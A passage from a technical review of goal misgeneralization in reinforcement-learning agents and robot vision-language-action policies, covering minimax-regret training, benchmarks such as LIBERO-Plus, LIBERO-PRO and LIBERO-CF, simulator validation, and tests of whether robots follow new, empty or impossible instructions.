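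Performance on ordinary levels also helps to interpret the proxy return. In Keys and Chests, a mouse that had never learned to visit chests would end up holding a lot of keys, just like a mouse that valued keys too much. Success on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests rules out the simpler explanation, that the mouse never learned to visit chests.

The proxy return is needed because an agent that is competent in ordinary levels can lose that competence in the test. That happened to the agent in the slides by Langosco and colleagues when the image contrast changed, and its score on ordinary levels would not have predicted this. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case study of goal misgeneralization without enough evidence to show that the agent pursued the wrong goal. The agent trains in a small world where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava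 never moves. When either moves, the agent gets stuck. It may be trying to reach the old corner, which would be a goal failure, but a memorised route would produce the same result. Measuring how often the agent reaches that corner from new starting positions would help distinguish the two explanations.

Even together, the two checks don't fully show that an agent could have done what its designer intended. In Cheese in the Corner, a good score on ordinary levels shows only that the mouse can reach the corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and dish start together on a random free square, so a good score shows that the mouse can find its way almost anywhere. If that mouse then goes to the dish when the cheese is elsewhere, poor navigation is unlikely to be the reason.

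### Training against regret

The study mainly aimed to prevent the failure. In its method, minimax regret, an adversary chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, while the agent learns to reduce it. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary gives it more of those levels without anyone having to identify the proxy beforehand.

In theory, minimizing worst-case regret provides a guarantee that ordinary training lacks. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum therefore has regret of at most ε under any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after training. The guarantee covers only levels the adversary could have chosen, and it assumes the reward is correct in all of them.

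In practice, the adversary has to find the useful levels and estimate the regret in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training data from 0.001% to 10%. In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomization needed about 10%, while every regret-based method worked with 1%. The strongest of these, ACCEL, also edits levels to make similar ones. When it had the exact regret, it succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share tested. With a share of zero, it succeeded only if its edits could create distinguishing levels.

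Calculating the exact regret required a program that solved each level, and such a program would rarely be available for a robot. The more realistic version estimated the best possible return from the agent's highest score so far. This estimate was poor in Keys and Chests, where agents seldom got a high score by luck, and ACCEL did worse there than domain randomization. Training longer on the same mix of levels didn't fully substitute for the regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, but at lower shares it still did worse than most of the regret-based methods even after 1.5 billion steps.

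### From games to robots

These experiments show that an evaluator who knows the likely proxy can separate the two failures by measurement. They are very weak evidence of how often robots fail this way, because the researchers built the games to produce the failure. In the clearest case, Cheese on a Dish, observations are grids of 0s and 1s, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's once to encourage agents to follow the dish. The failure rate depended heavily on this encoding. When they encoded each position once, every training method was fairly resistant to the failure, even when few training levels distinguished the two goals.

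It is also hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the 89% preference for the yellow gem. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, if either, within 200 steps.

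This design requires researchers to list the objects but not to guess which one the agent will prefer, and the "neither" outcome separates failures of skill from choices. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to fit a single score for each object, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. But they used one network design and trained each agent only once. A list of objects would also miss a goal such as "go right", which isn't an object.

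Someone evaluating a robot could use the same three-way record, since the objects on a table are easy to list. But the robot still has to grip and carry the bowl after reaching it, while the mouse only has to reach the dish. The record would therefore have to include which object the robot went for as well as what it delivered.

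## What sim-to-real and robustness benchmarks vary, and what they leave untested

Roboticists already test policies outside their training conditions, commonly through sim-to-real transfer and robustness benchmarks. The benchmarks change something about a familiar simulated task and score the policy again. Both kinds of test involve a distribution shift, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Moving the coin made the intended goal and the proxy require different actions, but many shifts in robotics do not.

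### Domain randomization

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested domain randomization in grid worlds. For a robot, this means training in many versions of a simulation, each with new values for the kinds of property that *ROBOGATE* (2026) lists, such as friction, mass, textures and lighting. The aim is to make the real world more likely to resemble something the policy has practised on.

Dactyl, a robot hand that OpenAI presented in 2018, was a well-known early success in sim-to-real transfer. OpenAI trained its policy only in simulation, with randomized friction, masses and appearances, and the hand then turned a real block to a series of requested orientations. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) randomized only what the cameras recorded. Most of its 3,629 simulated demonstrations have random lighting, camera settings, backgrounds and robot colours. Hickok trained four VLAs on them and ran the same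 networks on a low-cost physical arm, in a setting absent from the training data. The best of the four, Galaxea 0.5, completed 24 of 45 real trials, compared with 30 of 45 in simulation.

Transfer like this is good evidence of robust skill, because the policy has to cope with real light, real friction and imperfect motors. It is much weaker evidence that the policy learned the intended goal. Cues that coincided with that goal in training usually still do on the real robot, so a policy that relies on them still succeeds.

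In both examples, something besides the randomization made the goal matter. Dactyl's target orientation kept changing. If it had stayed the same, a policy that ignored it would have transferred just as well. Hickok's instructions name particular objects, and the table sometimes holds another object of the same kind, so the robot has to choose between them.

### Nuisance changes and counterfactual changes

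Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, sort test changes by whether they alter what the robot has to do. Let $a^*(s, \ell)$ be the action that scene $s$ and instruction $\ell$ require. Changing them to $s'$ and $\ell'$ is a nuisance change if $a^*(s', \ell') = a^*(s, \ell)$, so the familiar action is still correct, and a counterfactual change if the required actions differ. "Action" here covers the target, the outcome and roughly where the robot must reach, but not every small adjustment of the arm.

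Chen and colleagues applied this rule to four kinds of change. Extending it to the other common ones gives the following:

| What the test changes | Kind of change | What the robot now has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting, background, textures, image noise | Nuisance | The same as before |
| Camera position | Nuisance | The same, using a different view |
| Friction and mass | Nuisance | The same, perhaps with a firmer grip |
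| The arm's starting pose | Nuisance | The same, by a different path |
| The wording of the instruction | Nuisance | The same as before |
| An object's colour or size | Usually nuisance | The same, unless the request depends on colour or size |
| Extra objects on the table | Usually nuisance | The same, while leaving the new objects alone |
| A small shift of the target | Borderline | The same, with a visual correction |
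| Two objects trading places | Counterfactual | Reach somewhere else for the same object |
| A new target, destination or task | Counterfactual | Bring about a different outcome |

Nuisance changes can still cause failures. Yang and colleagues varied the conditions of two simple RoboLab tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl. π0.5 succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials under each change of lighting, but in only 60% when the camera on the robot's wrist moved. These results can help people decide how carefully to mount a camera. But a robot that always put the banana in the bowl, whatever the instruction, could have scored the same on the first task as one that followed instructions.

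A counterfactual change also detects only some proxies. Suppose the bowl and the plate trade places and the request is still for the bowl. A robot that reaches for the bowl's usual position will pick up the plate and fail, but a robot that always fetches the bowl, regardless of the request, will pass. Only a request for the plate would expose the second robot. An evaluator therefore needs a different change for each proxy the robot might plausibly have learned.

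### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests ten models on LIBERO tasks with seven kinds of change: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures and image noise. Six of these are nuisance changes. Layout combines two tests, since some trials add distracting objects and others move the target. Five of the models did only slightly worse with distractors but much worse when the target moved, a difference that a single layout score would hide.

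Changes to the camera viewpoint and the starting pose reduced success rates the most. π0 fell from 94.2% on the original tasks to 15.8% with a new viewpoint and 6.6% with a new starting pose. Rewording the instruction lowered the ten models' success rates by an average of 25 percentage points, the second-smallest drop among the seven types of change. OpenVLA-OFT fell 15.6 points, from 97.1% to 81.5%.

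A small drop in success when an instruction is reworded has at least three possible explanations: the model may identify the task from the meaning of the new sentence, from a few keywords, or mostly from the image. The score can't distinguish them because the original action is still correct after the rewording. Fei and colleagues considered keyword matching unlikely because success barely fell even though some of their rewrites replaced the keywords with common-sense descriptions.

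Fei and colleagues then removed the instruction altogether. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite, where the image is enough to identify the task. They report a marked drop only on the Long suite, which is surprising because Goal is the suite whose first image fits all ten tasks. The scoring rule still rewarded the original task, so the test measured whether the model needed an instruction, not whether it would follow a new one.

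Fei and colleagues' goal-replacement test was a true counterfactual: they changed the target in both the instruction and the goal predicate to another object in the same scene, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero. That score alone could mean that the models could not grip the new target. But when Fei and colleagues checked the rollouts (recordings of what the robot did), they found that the models tended to keep fetching the original object, which is better evidence of a goal failure than the low score.

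In Fei and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT lost 15.6 points when only the wording of the instructions changed. Their conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely therefore goes further than their results, because a model that did so would have lost nothing. More likely, the instruction had some influence, but seldom enough to redirect the robot to a different object. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, from new instructions in familiar scenes.

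### LIBERO-PRO and the instruction that never arrived

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the appearance and positions of objects, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. They reported that models scoring above 90% on ordinary LIBERO fell to 0.0% in some conditions, mainly when positions or tasks changed. They took this as evidence that the models had memorized action sequences and layouts.

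A fault in the released code undermines that conclusion for the changed tasks. Chen and colleagues explain that LIBERO-PRO writes each new instruction and goal predicate into the file that defines the task. The evaluation program read the predicate from this file but took the instruction from the file's name, which still had the original wording. The robot might therefore receive a request for the soup while the simulator checked whether the sauce was in the basket.

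Under this code, a policy would score zero whether it followed its instruction perfectly or ignored it and repeated the original task, so a zero does not show that the policy ignored the instruction. Zhou and colleagues may not have used this exact version of the code for their published scores, but their formula for a task change replaces the goal predicate and leaves the instruction unchanged, which is consistent with the fault. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the problem.

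The fault has the opposite effect on the reworded instructions. The policy received the familiar sentence, so a high score is no evidence that it could handle a paraphrase. The fault doesn't affect the results for changed positions, because the original instruction is correct in those trials. On the Goal suite with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials, while OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none.

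Chen and colleagues corrected the program and tested the official versions of two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7. The table gives the success rates for π0.5, each from 500 trials. It omits changes to the surroundings because the public release lacks the files for them.

| Suite | Original task | Reworded instruction | New object appearance | Swapped positions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
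| Spatial | 98.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 94.4% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| Goal | 96.4% | 94.6% | 88.8% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| Long | 91.8% | 90.8% | 66.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% |

In every suite, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 each did better under both nuisance changes than under either counterfactual change. GR00T-N1.7 never exceeded 2.2% with swapped positions and scored between 9.0% and 51.4% on new tasks. So the collapse is real, though less complete for π0.5 than the original scores of zero indicated.

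Chen and colleagues also checked that the new instructions were arriving and that the new tasks were possible. They wrote a scripted program, called an oracle, that reads the target's name from the instruction and fetches the object using its exact position in the simulator. On the new tasks in the Object suite, the oracle succeeded in 90 of 100 trials, while π0.5 succeeded in 11.0%. Missing instructions and impossible tasks therefore can't explain most of π0.5's failures. But the oracle doesn't have to find anything in a camera image, so its score doesn't show that π0.5 had the skill to pick up each object from where it stood.

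Combining nuisance and counterfactual changes in one robustness score would hide most of the failure under counterfactual changes. π0.5 averaged about 91% across the four suites under nuisance changes and 26% under counterfactual ones. A benchmark with six nuisance changes and one counterfactual change would give an average of about 82%, which looks like moderately good robustness.

Separating the two averages does not show why the robot failed. Swapping positions can require the robot to lift an object from a place where it has never practised lifting it, so some low scores may reflect a lack of skill. Chen and colleagues therefore also labelled 381 trials by what the robot did.

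### Validating a simulator by its success rates

All of these scores come from simulation, so their practical value depends on whether policies behave similarly on real robots. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of sim-to-real research, describes the success rate as a widely used measure of transfer.

To validate a simulator, researchers usually run several policies both in the simulator and on a physical robot, then correlate the two sets of success rates. Pearson's r is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Many studies also report the mean maximum rank violation, which is zero if the simulator never ranks two policies in the wrong order.

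The published correlations are often high. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports values from 0.90 to 0.94 on three tasks. *DREAM* (2026) reports 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, but with only three policies. With so few policies, unrelated scores would reach 0.98 by chance about 6% of the time.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports r = 0.983 across six policies, with 90 trials for each. The simulator is a world model, a neural network that generates video of what would happen if the robot made certain movements. For each simulated trial, the network received the first camera image and the action sequence from the matching real trial. GPT-5 then judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded.

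None of these correlations shows that policies fail for the same reasons in the simulator and on the robot. They use only S, the share of completed requests, so W, the share of trials in which the robot completes a different task, can still differ greatly between the two.

Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 50% and 20% of trials both in the simulator and on the physical robot, so that the correlation r between simulated and real success rates is exactly 1. In the simulator, every failure could be a drop, because the simulated objects are too slippery. On the physical robot, every failure could be a skillful delivery of the wrong object. A team that relied on the simulator would work on the robot's grip and miss the problem with its choice of object.

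The success rates don't even have to be close. On a task that involved stacking dishes, *SimFoundry* (2026) compared three policies:

| Policy | Success on the real robot | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

The correlation is 0.883, with no rank violations, but π0 failed in 66% of the simulated trials and none of the real ones.

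Hickok found a gap in the other direction. Four VLAs and an agent based on a language model ranked the same in simulation and on the physical arm (r = 0.90), but all five did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 points. Much of the gap on tasks of putting objects in a bin arose because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. One VLA, GR00T N1.7, put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated trials but in only three of the nine real ones. The rankings matched even though the simulation largely lacked one of the main causes of real failures.

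The result from Tu and colleagues is also limited as evidence about goals, because the world model replayed actions from the real trials and the policies never had to choose an object by looking at the generated images. If a robot had reached for the wrong object in the real trial, that reach was already in the input. The correlation therefore measures how well the world model predicts the outcome of given movements, not whether a policy would choose the same object in the simulated scene.

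### Comparing the types of failure

A few studies in 2026 also compared how policies failed. Hickok trained one copy of GR00T N1.6 on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones, then tested each in the setting it was trained in, on 906 matched trials. The two copies' success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across 15 combinations of task and object novelty.

Hickok then labelled each failure as a wrong object, a failed grasp or a poor placement. The proportions were fairly similar in reality and simulation. With familiar objects, for example, poor placement accounted for 69% of real failures and 62% of simulated ones on tasks that involved positioning one object relative to others. But when both copies failed a matched trial, they failed in the same way only 47% of the time. The reported Cohen's κ was 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which implies that chance alone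 would have produced about 36% agreement.

The two copies had different training data and the objects were not in identical positions, so the simulator may not have caused the mismatch. But the study shows how a simulator can reproduce which tasks are hard, and even the rough mix of failures, without predicting what will go wrong in a particular trial.

*SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) compared individual trials of the same policies on a physical robot and in videos generated by a world model. Seven versions of π0.5 cleared a table in both settings. In the ordinary task, utensils go in one bin and trash in another, and a second task reverses the destinations. For each object, annotators who didn't know which videos were real recorded separately whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and placed it.

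These separate scores show differences that the final outcome hides. One version placed 31% of the objects in the ordinary task and another placed 29% in the reversed task, but the first followed the instruction for 88% of objects and the second for only 75%. The second version therefore made mistakes about what to do with an object about twice as often.

Tseng and colleagues assigned each failed trial to the first criterion it violated and checked whether the matching generated trial ended in the same category. Their model did better on this test than three competing world models, on average and in every category. Comparing failure categories is much closer to what is needed to validate a goal failure than comparing success rates. Their overall correlation of 0.929 is less informative because it pools the three criteria. Robots follow instructions more often than they place objects successfully,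 so a simulator that reproduced only this pattern would still get some correlation.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found much poorer agreement when they tested seven world models in *WorldFailBench*. They distinguished planning failures, such as choosing the wrong target or skipping a step, from execution failures, such as dropping the right object. In one example, a robot drops the cloth it was meant to collect, while in the generated video it tries to grasp the basket. A pass/fail comparison would count these two trials as agreeing.

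The main experiment used five policies on 20 RoboTwin tasks, with the ordinary RoboTwin simulator as the reference. The world models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points. Rerunning the reference simulator gave a difference of only 6 points, so random variation explains little of the error.

DW05, the world model that best tracked success rates, had a correlation of 0.597 for success, 0.456 for planning failures and 0.348 for execution failures. Its correlation for the stage at which each policy failed was only 0.052, compared with 0.903 between two runs of the reference simulator. Because DW05 tracked success only moderately well, these results don't establish how well a world model with a success correlation near 0.98 would reproduce failures. The reference was also a simulator, so even a world model that matched it perfectly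 could show a policy choosing different objects than it would on a real robot.

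## Simulated robots given a different instruction, or none

Several studies in 2026 loaded a familiar starting scene in simulation, changed only the instruction, and checked whether the robot completed the requested task or another one. This directly measures W, the share of trials in which the robot completes an unintended task.

Because the scene stays the same, any consistent change in behaviour must come from the instruction. The new task must be feasible in that scene, or a failure would show nothing about the robot's choice. Many policies use random noise to generate movements, so the strictest studies fix the random seed as well.

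### New requests in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues used this design for LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 tasks set in LIBERO scenes. The policies had trained in these scenes but had little or no practice at the new tasks. In some tasks, the target is an object that used to be part of the background. Others have a different target, are longer, or involve objects that were absent from the policies' LIBERO training. Each policy attempted each task 50 times.

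Fang and colleagues recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot completed the requested task. They recorded the same for the old task, which the policy had practised in that scene. The table gives averages over the benchmark's four groups of tasks. X-VLA is smaller than the other three models.

| Model | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Touched old task's object | Completed old task |
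|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

If no trial counted for both tasks, π0.5 completed either the requested task or the old one in about 74% of trials, and only 18% of those completions were of the requested task. Its success rate of 13.2% could therefore wrongly suggest that it had lost most of its skill. OpenVLA-OFT almost never did anything but the old task.

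The results also include capability failures. π0.5 completed the requested task less than half as often as it touched the requested object. In the tasks that ask for background objects, π0 touched the right object in 70.9% of trials but completed the task in only 34.4%. The pattern also has exceptions, such as X-VLA on the longer jobs, where it completed the requested task in 47.6% of trials and the old one in 9.1%.

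Fang and colleagues removed the old target from the scenes with background objects and repeated the same instructions to see how much it had contributed to the failures. Average success for OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, and π0.5 alone went from 24.4% to 54.4%. The policies had the same skills in both versions, so many of the original failures were not due to missing skill. Some of the improvement may have come from reduced clutter, which could be tested by removing a different object instead. π0.5 still failed in almost half the trials without the old target, so it had capability failures too.

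Fang and colleagues then tried to strengthen the instruction's influence without retraining the policy. Their method computes one movement with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and another without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

Setting ω = 1 gives the policy's ordinary movement. The π0.5 experiments used ω = 1.5, and in the better version a separate network trained without language supplied $a_{\text{uncond}}$. Completions of the requested task rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and completions of the old task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. The instruction was therefore already influencing the movements in a useful way, but too weakly. Most of the lost old-task completions became failures to complete either task, so weakening the old habit was easier than getting the new task done.

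### The same test on a physical arm

Fang and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a physical Franka arm, in eight scenes with three possible tasks each. They trained it with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and one demonstration of each of the other two, except in one scene where the other two tasks involved unfamiliar objects and had no demonstrations. They then ran ten trials per instruction and moved the objects between trials.

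On the eight well-practised tasks, the robot succeeded in 62 of 80 trials. The published breakdown also lists what it did when it failed. Added up over the 16 less-practised tasks, the outcomes were:

| What the robot did | Trials out of 160 |
|---|---|
| Completed the requested task | 61 |
| Attempted the requested task and failed | 43 |
| Completed a different task | 47 |
| Attempted a different task and failed | 7 |
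| Made no clear attempt at any task | 2 |

The success rate was 38%, but the robot completed some task, requested or not, in 68% of trials. In 47 of the 99 failures, it completed a different task from the one requested. In 37 of those 47, it did the scene's well-practised task. In the other ten, it did a third task, such as picking up a basketball instead of a cube.

Two of the tasks had the same success rate, 2 out of 10, but the robot failed them in different ways. When it was told to put only the apple on a tray, it also added the banana in eight trials, as it had in training. When it was told to put a cup in a basket, it attempted the right task every time but failed eight times. More practice with the basket might fix the second problem, but the robot already handles the apple well and needs to learn to stop after placing it.

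The wrong completions were also concentrated in a few scenes, with 27 of the 47 coming from the apple and banana scene and a scene with three identical cups in a row. When asked for the left or right cup, the robot picked up the middle one in 15 of 20 trials. The cups require much the same grip, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the error.

On four of the less-practised tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of those tasks, 8 with one demonstration of each, and 22 with two. The demonstrations both taught the movements and broke the link between the scene and a single task, so we can't tell which effect contributed more to the improvement.

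### No instruction at all

Fang and colleagues also ran the ordinary LIBERO tasks without the instructions. They counted a run as a success if the robot completed the task that the instruction would have specified.

| Model, without an instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% |
| π0 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% |
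| π0.5 | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% |

With their instructions, the three models averaged between 94.2% and 97.1%. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 50.05% for π0.5 with a blank instruction.

All three models scored lowest on Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task. A score of about 10% there could come from a robot that hardly acts without an instruction, or from one that completes the same task every time. The test divides its trials equally among ten tasks, so a robot that always put the bowl on the plate would score exactly 10%. So would a robot that acted in only a tenth of its trials and happened to do the right task each time.

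Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured the difference directly in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. They tested six checkpoints (saved copies of trained networks) on the Goal suite. Five were public releases and one was their own fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. They used 20 starting states from each of the ten tasks, 200 in all. All ten tasks are possible from every state, but LIBERO assigns each state to one of them, which Jang and colleagues call its designated task.

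They ran each state with its original instruction, then again with an empty one and with other replacements. The fixtures and random seeds stayed the same, so they could compare outcomes state by state. The simulator tested all ten goal predicates after every step, for up to 300 steps. Each trial then went into one of four categories:

- **Completion:** the robot completed any of the ten tasks.
- **Attempt:** it completed nothing, but its gripper touched an object or fixture.
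- **Non-contact motion:** it touched nothing, but the gripper moved at least 5 cm.
- **Non-start:** it touched nothing and moved less than 5 cm.

No checkpoint had a single non-start with an empty instruction, and most completed some task in a large share of trials:

| Checkpoint | Designated task, original instruction | Designated task, empty instruction | Any task, empty instruction | Most common completion, empty instruction |
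|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 9.0% | 94.0% | Bowl on plate (119 trials) |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues | 92.5% | 6.5% | 63.0% | Wine bottle on rack (52) |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 5.0% | 56.5% | Bowl on plate (70) |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 3.0% | 43.5% | Bowl on cabinet (45) |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 2.5% | 30.5% | Bowl on plate (53) |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | Stove turned on (5) |

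With an empty instruction, the usual score would count 91% of π0.5's trials as failures. But the model completed a task other than the designated one in 85% of all trials and completed nothing in only 6%, so its ability to complete tasks had barely declined.

Even a metric that counts the completion of any task can miss a consistent choice of object. Fast-WAM, which learns to predict video as well as movements, completed a task in only 30.5% of trials, but it touched the bowl first in 186 of the 200.

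SmolVLA, the exception in the second-to-last column, is a stronger case. It completed almost nothing, yet it touched the stove first in 198 trials. It may have been trying to turn the stove on and failing, or it may have habitually moved in that direction. It was also the least successful checkpoint with ordinary instructions, so weak skill may explain part of the result. When the instruction was "do something", it touched nothing in 153 trials, though its arm still moved, typically by about 42 cm.

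### Impossible requests and attempts to keep the robot still

Jang and colleagues also gave the two GR00T checkpoints impossible instructions, including "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither checkpoint kept the robot still in any of 400 trials. Instead, they completed one of the ten ordinary tasks in 61.0% and 73.0% of trials. When the instructions named objects that weren't there, the fine-tuned checkpoint completed a task in 63.5% of trials.

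These policies get little training in holding still. Each demonstration begins with a request and ends when the person has completed it, and some training sets leave out the moments when the robot was stationary. A policy may therefore never have been trained on an instruction whose correct response was to stay still.

Jang and colleagues put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction, but none of the six checkpoints ever held still. Three of them completed more unrequested tasks than they had without it. The added sentence also reduced SmolVLA's success on ordinary requests from 75.5% to 1.0%.

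An external check worked better. At the start of a trial, it compared the movements the policy produced for the given instruction with those for an empty one, and kept the arm still if the difference was no larger than ordinary random variation. With five checkpoints, it stopped the robot in at least 96% of trials with an empty, vague or nonsense instruction and wrongly blocked at most 5% of ordinary requests. But with π0.5, it blocked 22% of ordinary requests and let through 34% of trials with the instruction "xxx".

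The researchers also retrained three copies of GR00T, replacing 15% of the training instructions with blank, neutral or random text, and trained them to hold still in response. None completed a task in 1,800 trials with an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx", although two often drifted more than 5 cm. When the instruction involved an absent object, such as "turn on the television", the copies still completed some other task in 66% to 70% of trials. They had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like a request, but not to recognise when a request was impossible.

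### Why policies follow new requests in some scenes

The same study suggests that policies that act without an instruction can also follow one very well, which seems to contradict LIBERO-CF. When Jang and colleagues replaced the original Goal instruction with the instruction for another Goal task, the two GR00T checkpoints completed the new task in 92.0% and 96.0% of trials. With an empty instruction, they had completed that task from the same states in only 3.0% and 5.0% of trials.

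Xie and Alanwar (2026) found in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that whether OpenVLA-OFT follows a changed instruction depends largely on the scene. They ran the model for 21,350 trials across three LIBERO suites. In some trials, they swapped the instruction for that of another task possible in the same scene. In the Goal suite, the model completed the new task in 97% of swapped trials. In the Object suite, it completed the new task in 0% to 1% and the original task in 97% to 100%.

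These were separate copies of the model, one for each suite, but a single copy trained on all the suites gave much the same result, with 98% on Goal and 0% on Object. The contrast therefore can't come from one copy having learned language better than another. It also can't come from the kind of software fault that affected LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, because a robot that never received the new Goal instructions could not have followed them so reliably.

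The difference between the suites matches how much the instruction adds to the image in each. LIBERO-CF draws heavily on scenes like those in Object, where the layout is enough to identify the usual task. Its low scores are therefore compatible with the high scores on swapped Goal instructions.

The two tests also differ in how familiar the requests are. After a Goal swap, the requested task is one the policy was trained on in the same scene, while most LIBERO-CF tasks are new to the policy in their scenes. Success after a Goal swap therefore shows only that the policy can choose among ten known tasks. *LangGap* (2026) makes it possible to study the difference between these cases by adding 59 tasks that start from exactly the same scenes as existing LIBERO tasks, with training demonstrations for 16 of them and none for the other 43.

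Other studies support the result for scenes with one usual target. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two models that also learn to predict video. When they asked for another visible, reachable object in the Object scenes, the robot made a committed move towards the old target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a policy trained to put a particular fruit on a plate still reached for that fruit in all ten trials after the experimenters changed the name in the instruction.

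The size of the effect depends on the model and the test. Xie and Alanwar also ran π0.5, which followed 97% of swapped instructions in Goal. In the Object suite, it completed the requested task in 28% of trials, the old task in 30% and neither in 42%. Jiang and colleagues also tested π0.5 in Object and reported 11.5% for the requested task and 69.5% for the old one. The studies may have used different requests or releases of the model, which could explain part of the difference.

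### What following an instruction can mean

Zhang and colleagues suggest one reason for the trials in which π0.5 did neither task. They requested a different object in five Object scenes and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a model called TurboVLA went to where the scene's old target stood. π0, π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scene, although that object was now somewhere else.

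A policy with the second habit responds to the instruction but still goes to the wrong place. In the Goal suite, this would usually look like success because every object stays close to its training position. A policy could therefore follow 97% of swapped instructions without finding the named object in the camera image. Detecting this requires a test that moves the object as well as one that changes the instruction.

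High scores on Goal also don't show that the policy uses the object's name. Jiang and colleagues replaced only the object words in Goal instructions with random nouns. π0.5 still completed the original task in 81.5% of trials, compared with 98.0% with the intact instruction and 11.7% with a completely random sentence. Much of its performance must therefore have come from the remaining words or the form of the sentence, perhaps because these were enough to tell ten familiar instructions apart.

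Xie and Alanwar's results are broadly similar. OpenVLA-OFT followed a paraphrased Goal instruction as often as the original. It completed the requested task in 74% of trials when only the content words remained and in 67% when 30% of the words were missing. With scrambled letters or no text, the rate fell to 10% to 13%, and the policy reverted to turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the stove. The policy tolerates changes in wording while choosing from a short list of tasks.

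An instruction may also lose its influence during a trial, once the arm's position indicates which task is under way. In an example from *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026), the experimenters changed the request after the arm had started moving, and the robot still carried the original object to the plate.

Jang and colleagues measured a similar effect in their own version of GR00T by giving it the same image with each of the ten Goal instructions and comparing the movements it produced. At the start of a trial, random variation could explain the difference between movements in only 11.1% of pairs. By step 75, when the robot had usually touched something, it could explain the difference in 94.6% of pairs. Swapping the instruction before the trial therefore gives the most favourable estimate of how well these policies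 respond to a request.

### Whether scene design is the cause

The suites also differ in other ways, so the contrast between them does not establish a cause. Xie and Alanwar tried to create the effect deliberately. They trained one policy on Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every main-camera image, using a different colour for each task, so that the image identified the task throughout training, as it does in Object. They trained a second policy on the same demonstrations without the squares.

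When the square and the instruction indicated different tasks, the policy trained with squares followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for the policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy trained with squares completed the task indicated by the square in only 7% to 8% of trials. If an uninformative instruction were enough to make a policy ignore language, this policy should have followed the colour instead.

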